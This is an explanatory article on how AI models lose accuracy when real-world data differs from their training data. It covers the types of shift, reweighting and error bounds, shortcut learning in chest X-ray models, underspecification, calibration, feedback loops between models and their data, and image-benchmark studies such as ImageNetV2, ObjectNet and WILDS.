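# Robustness of AI systems to real-world data that differs from training data, and how governments test for it

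## What does it mean for real-world data to differ from training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test an AI system and the data the system receives in use. Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so what they do well depends on those examples. A system that reads medical scans can pass its tests and then make more mistakes after a hospital replaces its scanners, even though nobody has altered the system. The same can happen to a chatbot that gains many users in another country. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions change in this way.

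Governments have long been interested in this problem because they oversee the certification of aircraft, medicines and other products that can kill people when they fail. AI fits those procedures badly because, as Lohn (2020) argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, designers often cannot foresee the range of situations an AI system will meet. As general-purpose models have spread, several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate the most advanced of these models.

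### Training, testing and the assumption between them

Developers train a model on many examples. Each pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with the correct answer y, called a label (here, pneumonia or no pneumonia). A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, to minimize its error on these examples. A good score on the training examples is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, because a program that simply stored every X-ray with its label would get all of them right but could only guess about a new patient. Developers therefore keep some examples, called the test set, out of training and use them to evaluate the finished model.

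The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the error rate on a test set estimates the error rate in the whole population from which the examples came, much as a poll estimates an election result. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and about 10,000 are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to that population, so if next year's patients come from a different one, adding test examples from the old one does not help.

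The usual procedure assumes that training data, test data and the data in use all come from the same probability distribution, meaning that each combination of input and answer is as likely to appear in one as in another. Developers normally make the training and test data match by shuffling one collection and splitting it. Lohn noted that test data almost always come from the same set of samples as the training data. Developers can only hope that the data in use will match too. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), who measured how models age in *Drift Happens*, write that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the world keeps changing after the data collection stops.

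Data from the same source as the training data are "in-distribution", and data from a different source are "out-of-distribution". Medical researchers similarly call a test on the original population "internal validation" and a test on people from another place, period or type of clinic "external validation" (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

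### What can change

Write p(x, y) for how often input x occurs together with answer y. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting this up:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common each answer is. p(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input for a given answer. The standard types of shift differ in which of these terms changes and which stays the same.

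In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the brightness and contrast of the images are unlike anything in the training set.

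Label shift means that the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given label, p(x|y), does not. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January pneumonia is far more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

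Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the example "Which team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain, although Messi has since moved to Inter Miami.

When a disease becomes more common, p(y|x) changes too. For example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic than before it. Some writers therefore classify a change in how common an outcome is as concept drift, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. Separating the two is more useful because they have different remedies. If sick patients look the same as before and only their number has changed, a statistician can often correct the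 model without new diagnoses, but if the right answers have changed, somebody usually has to collect new ones.

Data can also shift when the mix of people using a system changes. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the training data as a weighted mix of groups, α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …, and the shift as a change in the weights α while each group stays the same. For example, if a speech recogniser gets 95% of sentences right for speakers of one dialect and 75% for speakers of another, its overall accuracy is 93% when nine in ten users speak the first dialect. If the two groups become equal in size, overall accuracy falls to 85%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

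Chatbot users differ from one another in this way. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted English-language prompts that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 by month, type of user and place. On a similarity score where values near 0 mean a large difference, prompts from different months averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places 0.05. The researchers then trained small open models on one user group's prompts and tested them on another group's, comparing each with the same model trained on the second group's prompts. With another AI model as judge, the models trained on the first group lost 88% of these comparisons on average. That figure measures how often their answers were judged worse, not how much worse they were.

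No model can be robust to every possible change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an absurd example in which everyone agrees tomorrow to call cats dogs and dogs cats. Every answer would then be wrong, but the pictures would stay the same, so nothing in them could reveal the change. A claim that a system is robust therefore only makes sense if it specifies which changes the system is robust to. Holzinger and Colletti point out that different types of change rarely occur alone. For example, a hospital that opens a clinic in a poorer district may well get new equipment, sicker patients and a different mix of ages all at once.

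### How to measure performance

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the clinic picks a threshold above which it acts. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be ill.

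A model can have a high AUC even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, because the ranking of patients would stay the same, but even women at extremely high risk would appear safe.

Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely a positive result is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value, can fall sharply under label shift. Suppose a screening test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people in each of two places.

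| | 20% of people are ill | 2% of people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people with a positive result | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The test hasn't changed, but the second place has so many healthy people that wrongly flagging one in ten of them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. Accuracy is still 90%, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would miss that five out of six alarms were false.

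Lipton and colleagues prove the general rule behind the example. The model's output depends only on the input x. If the inputs for ill people look the same as before, the model flags the same share of them, and likewise for healthy people. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore stay the same under label shift. Calibration is lost, so a predicted probability of 69% that was accurate in the first setting is far too high in the second.

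The same rule lets the clinic adjust its probabilities for the second location, where 11.6% of people test positive. If a share π of the people there is ill, the expected share of positives is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), and setting this equal to 0.116 gives π = 0.02. The clinic can therefore work out how common the disease is without diagnosing anyone. The calculation fails if the share of positives changed for a reason other than how common the disease is, such as a new scanner.

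The pattern can reverse for predictions about the future. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms the model uses, from prognosis, where present factors such as age and cholesterol help cause a later heart attack. A clinic with older patients has a different p(x), but the risk for a person of a given age and cholesterol level may well be the same. In that case, calibration stays the same and AUC changes. Published heart-disease models partly fit this idea. When other researchers tested them elsewhere, AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

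Pure label shift, in which p(x|y) stays fixed, is also an idealisation. Where a disease is rarer it is often milder too, which changes p(x|y). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed on hospital patients will typically miss more cases, and raise fewer false alarms, when general practitioners use it for screening. Sensitivity can vary widely between real datasets. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, a study of software that detects an irregular heart rhythm, one model found 58.3% of cases in one collection of recordings and 99.2% in another, with specificities of 99.3% and 89.7% respectively. The base-rate example therefore probably shows the least that can go wrong when a disease becomes rarer.

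### General-purpose models, and the systems around them

The scheme of p(x) and p(y|x) suits a model with one task and one training set. Large language models, which produce text and now power most chatbots and software agents, have many tasks and several sets of training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that these models are trained in stages, each with its own data, and that developers often keep some of the data secret. An input can be familiar from one stage and new to another. For example, a model may have read about everything in an oddly formatted programming request during its first stage, but still respond badly because the later stage that taught it to follow instructions contained nothing similar. Outside testers who cannot see the training data have trouble telling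 which inputs are out-of-distribution.

Real-world data can also differ from training data because of new dialects, laws and software tools, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The paper counts users' goals, as well as the text they type, as part of the distribution. It warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, resembles its training data.

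An AI system can handle some inputs that its model alone cannot. The model is the trained core, and the system is the product a company builds around it, including its tools, filters, data and users. A model whose training ended in 2022 has no data on where Messi plays now, but a system that lets the same model search the news can answer correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that some inputs can only be handled this way, because adjusting the model's parameters cannot supply a fact that is missing from all the available data. They concede that their formal result is true by design, and they leave open whether today's search-based systems beat retrained models in practice.

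Engineers outside AI have long relied on the same distinction. Lohn describes how car-safety standards allow two independent parts with middling grades to meet the strictest grade together, and how a company can make a self-driving car safer without changing its software by keeping it to dry, sunny places. But a system also has more parts that can change than a model does. If a search tool starts to return its results in a new format, the product can fail even though the model has not changed since the test. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration the testers used.

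### Natural change and deliberate attack

An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make a system fail, whereas nobody wants failure in the cases above. One well-known method is the adversarial perturbation, a small alteration to an input that drastically changes the output. The failure rate under new conditions is a useful measure for natural shift, but it is much less useful against an attacker, because someone who finds an input that would occur once in ten million ordinary uses can send it every day. The focus here is mainly on natural shift. Yang and colleagues similarly limit their survey to models used as their developers intended and leave deliberate misuse to a separate literature.

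Some cases fall between natural drift and deliberate attack. Spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through, which is an attack, though it looks like gradual drift to the filter's owner. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender that learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, customers notice and soon all apply in Oxfords, so the shoes no longer predict repayment. The data changed only because the lender used the model, even though the applicants were not attacking it.

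## Why can a model pass its tests and fail on different data?

Training and test data usually come from the same shuffled collection, so anything unusual about that collection ends up in both. If nearly all the training images for a pedestrian detector were taken in daylight, nearly all its test images were too, and poor performance at night barely affects its score.

### Training minimizes average error

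Suppose the detector gets 98% of images right by day and 70% at night. If 95% of the test images are taken by day, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. A city then uses it on roads where 40% of the images are taken at night, and its accuracy falls to 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%. The share of wrong answers nearly quadruples, from 3.4% to 13.2%, although only the mix of images has changed.

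A developer who scored day and night separately would notice the weakness, but training also helps to create it, because the training program minimizes the average error over all the examples. Suppose an adjustment would raise daytime accuracy by one percentage point and lower night-time accuracy by ten. On the training data, average accuracy would rise by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 points, so training favours the adjustment. With so few night images, a one-point gain by day outweighs any loss of less than 19 points at night. On the city's roads, however, the adjustment would lower average accuracy by 3.4 points.

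A model with enough parameters may avoid this trade-off by learning different rules for day and night, but its night-time rules are likely to be worse because it has few night images to learn from.

### Reweighting the training data

Developers who know the conditions of use in advance can give rare training examples more weight. Each example gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how common the input is in the training data and q(x) is how common it is in use. In the example, a day image gets 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 and a night image gets 0.40/0.05 = 8.

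Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show why this works. Write ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E for an average over a distribution:

E_p[w(x) · ℓ] = ∫ (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ · p(x) · p(y|x) dx dy = ∫ ℓ · q(x) · p(y|x) dx dy = E_q[ℓ]

The two p(x) terms cancel, so the weighted average error on the old data equals the ordinary average error on the new data. The same weights correct the test score to give the detector's accuracy in the city before anyone installs it there: 0.95 × 0.63 × 98% + 0.05 × 8 × 70% = 86.8%. The derivation assumes p(y|x) is the same for the old and new data, so it holds for covariate shift but fails under concept drift.

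Weighting also fails if the training data has no examples of some condition. Without any night images, p(x) is zero for night-time inputs, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no images to apply the weight to.

Having only a few examples is nearly as bad. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise estimate. For 10,000 images of which 500 show night, it is about 2,800. If only ten show night, each of them gets a weight of 400 and the effective sample size falls to about 62. One mislabelled night image then counts as much as 666 day images. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same problem when software estimates the weights, because the few training examples that resemble the new data get enormous weights. *Robust Covariate Shift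 Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) says the resulting model can depend heavily on a single data point. It also says the usual mathematical guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, and that this condition is often not met in practice.

Developers can compromise by raising the weights to a power below one; with a square root, a night image gets a weight of 2.8 instead of 8. This makes the result more stable, but it no longer matches the conditions of use exactly. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) weights the new data as well as the training data, which lets the method use more of the available examples. Reweighting is still least reliable when the shift is largest. It depends on estimates of how common each input is in the training data and in the new data, and Kimura and Hino note that these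 estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are very different.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

A more general result covers cases where p(y|x) changes too. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every model h in a given class, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here S (the source) is the training distribution, T (the target) is the distribution in use, and ε is the error rate on each.

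The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the models in the class can behave on inputs from S and T. Any two models disagree with each other at some rate on S and at some rate on T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models in the class. Estimating it requires inputs from both S and T but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on S and T. It is large if the same input has different right answers in S and T, because then no model can do well on both.

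The proof compares h with this best joint model, h*. Whenever h is wrong on T, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T exceeds their rate on S by at most ½ d, and on S they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

The bound rarely gives a usable number, partly because d depends on the worst pair of models. If two models agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, ½ d equals 1, and the developer learns only that the error rate is at most 100%. Calculating λ also requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a developer with enough of those would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

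Estimating d from a finite sample adds another term, 4√((2D log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where D measures the complexity of the model class, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each place and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The researchers illustrated their theory with a program that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative. With their values, D = 1,601 and m between 5,000 and 6,000, this term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. Still, a rough estimate of the distance between two product categories correlated with how much worse a model did when trained on one and tested on the other.

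Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained a tighter bound by replacing the worst pair with a more relevant one. They search for a simple second model that agrees with the model being checked on the training distribution but disagrees with it as often as possible on the new inputs. If even the best second model disagrees only slightly more often on the new inputs, the original model's error should not have grown much. On a wide range of image benchmarks, the bound held almost without exception, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The bound assumes that the original model's error grows no more than its disagreement with the second model. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because unlabelled inputs look the same whether or not the right answers have changed.

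### Shortcut learning

A model can also get the right answers for a reason that applies only to the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

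The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The higher score was misleading, because the same network reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined test. A separate network correctly identified which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

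To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the datasets differed only in how many of those patients came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
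|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the internal test and generally worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the internal scores were inflated. The evidence that the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its scores overlap. In the original experiment, the network trained on both systems did better in Indiana than the networks trained on either system alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The hospitals also labelled their images differently, and Mount Sinai counted more borderline cases as pneumonia.

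Using data from one hospital does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished without error between portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects the tube may score well everywhere, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

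### Underspecification

The hospital shortcut improved the test score, so training favored it. Models can also fail because the training data doesn't favor a good solution over a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test.

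An epidemic illustrates the problem. Early case numbers measure only how fast infections grow, which depends on β − 1/D, where β is how many people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at the same rate as one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. But in the standard epidemic model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 40% at the peak of the second. Both pairs of values fit the early data perfectly, and more data from the same early days would not help choose between them.

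In their main experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same images from the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The researchers also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

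| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 24 times as much between ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as it did on ordinary images. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, since that score had no clear relationship with accuracy on distorted images. For BiT on ObjectNet, the correlation was moderate, at 0.47. Underspecification explains why one copy fails more than another, but most of the fall in accuracy has other causes. Every ResNet-50 copy in the table did very badly on pixelated images,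 and the average fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between copies.

The differences can still matter in medicine. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. So a hospital that validates one copy and then installs a retrained one can't assume that the validation result applies to the new copy, even if both have the same score on the standard test.

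### Confidence on unfamiliar data

These failures would do less harm if models reported low confidence whenever they were likely to be wrong, because a hospital could then send the uncertain cases to a doctor. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether several methods for estimating confidence achieve this. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to small photographs in ten categories. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

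For an ordinary network, the median calibration error across the distorted sets was 12.7 percentage points, and in the worst quarter of cases it was at least 28.8. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales confidence using held-out data from the original source, reduced these figures to 4.9 and 18.0. It made calibration slightly worse on advertising data with artificial changes. The correction works well on familiar data, but the right amount of rescaling depends on the data.

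Calibration error does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, but a simpler experiment in the same paper does. The researchers trained models on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters from a different collection. Most methods still produced very confident answers. Such a classifier has to divide a total probability of 100% among the ten digits, and nothing in its training taught it to divide the total evenly when the image is not a digit.

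Averaging the answers of ten separately trained networks worked best overall. On the distorted photographs, it reduced the median calibration error to 3.7 points and the upper quartile to 11.0. Underspecification helps explain why. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images from the same categories. When the copies disagree, their average is less confident. But if they all share the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer.

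### Systems that change their own data

Sometimes the data changes because of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky. The higher interest makes these applicants more likely to default. A test on old loans cannot show this effect, because the model did not influence those loans.

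Ordinary training minimizes the loss on a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model's parameters θ and define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

where D(θ) is the distribution of cases Z that arises once the model is in use. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data on which they are judged.

To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose 70% of a high-risk group would default if the bank forecast a 50% default rate, and each extra point of forecast adds 0.2 points to the actual rate. A model trained on old loans might forecast 70%. Once the bank acts on this forecast, 74% default. The bank retrains the model on the new loans, the forecast rises to 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, forecast and outcome settle at 75%.

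The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the bank has caused some of the defaults that the model predicts. Minimizing the performative risk would not solve this. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast in this example is about 83%, and about 77% of borrowers then default. That forecast is too high, but its average error is lower than the calibrated forecast's because outcomes are easier to predict when a larger majority of borrowers default.

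Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved and a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, it may never settle. Hardt (2026) found in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably adjusted retraining can settle even when the model very strongly influences the data, as long as the data also contains a stable pattern that does not depend on the model.

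### Large language models

Recent experiments on large language models show similar failures but give weaker evidence about the causes. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in school mathematics problems that a model had already solved, keeping the steps the same and avoiding large numbers. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, whose parameters anyone can download. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, a widely used set of problems with several steps. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, most results stayed near or above 98%.

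One would expect this if the models had partly learned familiar problems instead of a general method. Barker and colleagues blame training that minimizes average error, along with test questions that leaked into the training data, but they cite earlier work for this rather than testing it. Part of the drop may also be chance, since a model that solves a problem once might fail on a second attempt even with the same numbers. Seegmiller and Preum found that their small language models did worse on prompts from user groups missing from the training data, which fits the first explanation more directly.

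The direct evidence for underspecification comes from an older experiment. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds and adapted each version to a task 20 times. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but they differed widely in how strongly they linked professions to men or women. The correlation between these links and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Repeating the experiment on a current model would be enormously expensive because the model would have to be trained from scratch several times.

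Language models can also change their own future training data, because the text they produce ends up on the internet, where developers collect it to train the next model. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that this process stabilizes if generated text makes up a small enough share of the new data. Hardt's analysis also covers this case and offers a new explanation of why such training can remain stable. But stability does not guarantee accuracy. As the bank's 75% forecast shows, a model can settle on a pattern that it helped to create.

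## How much performance is lost in controlled tests, and what reduces the loss?

Much of the controlled evidence comes from image classifiers that researchers tested between 2019 and 2021. In the usual experiment, researchers take models trained on one collection of photographs, test them on a second collection with the same categories, and compare their scores on the two. The models are now old, but the experiments shaped how researchers measure the loss, and some show how easily such measurements can mislead.

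### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet's creators gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that matched each category. Researchers then tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so by 2019 the scores might have partly reflected familiarity with those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Their new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and the workers who selected them followed the original instructions.

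Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Repeating the test with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, produced drops of 3 to 15 percentage points.

The loss could come from chance, tuning to the old test images, or a difference between the old and new photographs. With 10,000 test images, chance is too small to explain it. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the most rounds of tuning, but they generally lost slightly less than older ones. On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Tuning could still have caused an equal loss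 in every model, which this comparison would not detect.

Recht and colleagues recorded each photograph's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who chose it as an example of its category. They built three versions of the test set and checked the labels by hand in all three.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
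| To match the selection frequencies of the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| From all pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The headline result comes from the matched version, but the matching had a flaw. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that only about ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was partly luck. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. In ten flips, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time and looks exactly like a rigged one. In the same way, a Flickr picture with a measured frequency of 75% is more likely to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score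 is, because the unfiltered Flickr results contain many more mediocre pictures.

A simplified model in the same paper illustrates the size of this effect. If n workers judge each picture, the new test set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr results. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread among the Flickr pictures. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the paper's illustrative values, 29% of the "matched" test set would resemble unfiltered Flickr results.

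Engstrom and colleagues then showed each new image, and each of a sample of the old ones, to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The models did make the extra errors, so ImageNetV2 is good evidence that a small change in how people select test images can change scores a lot. It is much weaker evidence that models fail on new images that are as clear as the old ones.

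### Distorted photographs and unusual poses

Other researchers changed the images deliberately. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of distortion to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. The distortions include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, and the models had trained only on clean images. Some distortions hide an object more than others, so the researchers divided each model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same distortion c, adding up the error rates E over the five strengths s:

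CE_c = (Σ_s E_{s,c}) / (Σ_s E_{s,c} for AlexNet)

The average of this ratio over the 15 distortions is the mean corruption error. For ResNet-50 it was 76.7%, meaning that ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on distorted images. On clean images it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so only part of the improvement since AlexNet carried over to distorted images. The ratio was 57% for changes in brightness, nearly as good as on clean images, but 89% for blur like that of frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used a measure that counts only the errors the distortion adds, and found a negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet.

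ImageNet tends to show objects in typical places and from typical angles. ObjectNet, which D'Amour and colleagues used in their experiment on random seeds, tests how well models recognize objects when place and angle vary. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with a randomly assigned background, rotation and viewpoint for each picture. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, leading models were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

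Some of that loss has little to do with poses or backgrounds. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) gave models only the part of the picture that contains the object, which recovered around 10–15% of the loss. Borji also found that people struggle to recognise many ObjectNet pictures, and that models tended to get the same ones wrong. Even so, Borji concluded that the models did drastically worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

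### Shifts from real applications

Performance on ObjectNet or on images with artificial fog may not predict how well a model works in a real application, such as at a new hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents ten datasets, assembled with specialists in several fields, in which the shift comes from the application itself. The tasks include identifying animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras, finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and judging product reviews by new customers.

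Some of the ten datasets test models on entirely new sources. Others test them on groups that appear in the training data but may make up only a small share of it. One does both, using satellite images from later years and comparing results across regions of the world. A model that classifies land use from these images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Koh and colleagues only included datasets with a substantial drop in performance, so these losses are not typical of distribution shift in general. They also examined shifts that caused little or no loss, such as changes of location when recognising objects from a car, or changes of product category and period when judging whether reviews are positive. WILDS therefore shows that large losses happen under realistic conditions, but not how often.

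### Accuracy on the line

The models that did best on the original ImageNet test also did best on ImageNetV2. To see how general this pattern is, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each one in-distribution and out-of-distribution. When they plotted one score against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², a standard measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Giving a model more parameters or training it for longer changed both scores but kept the model on the same line.

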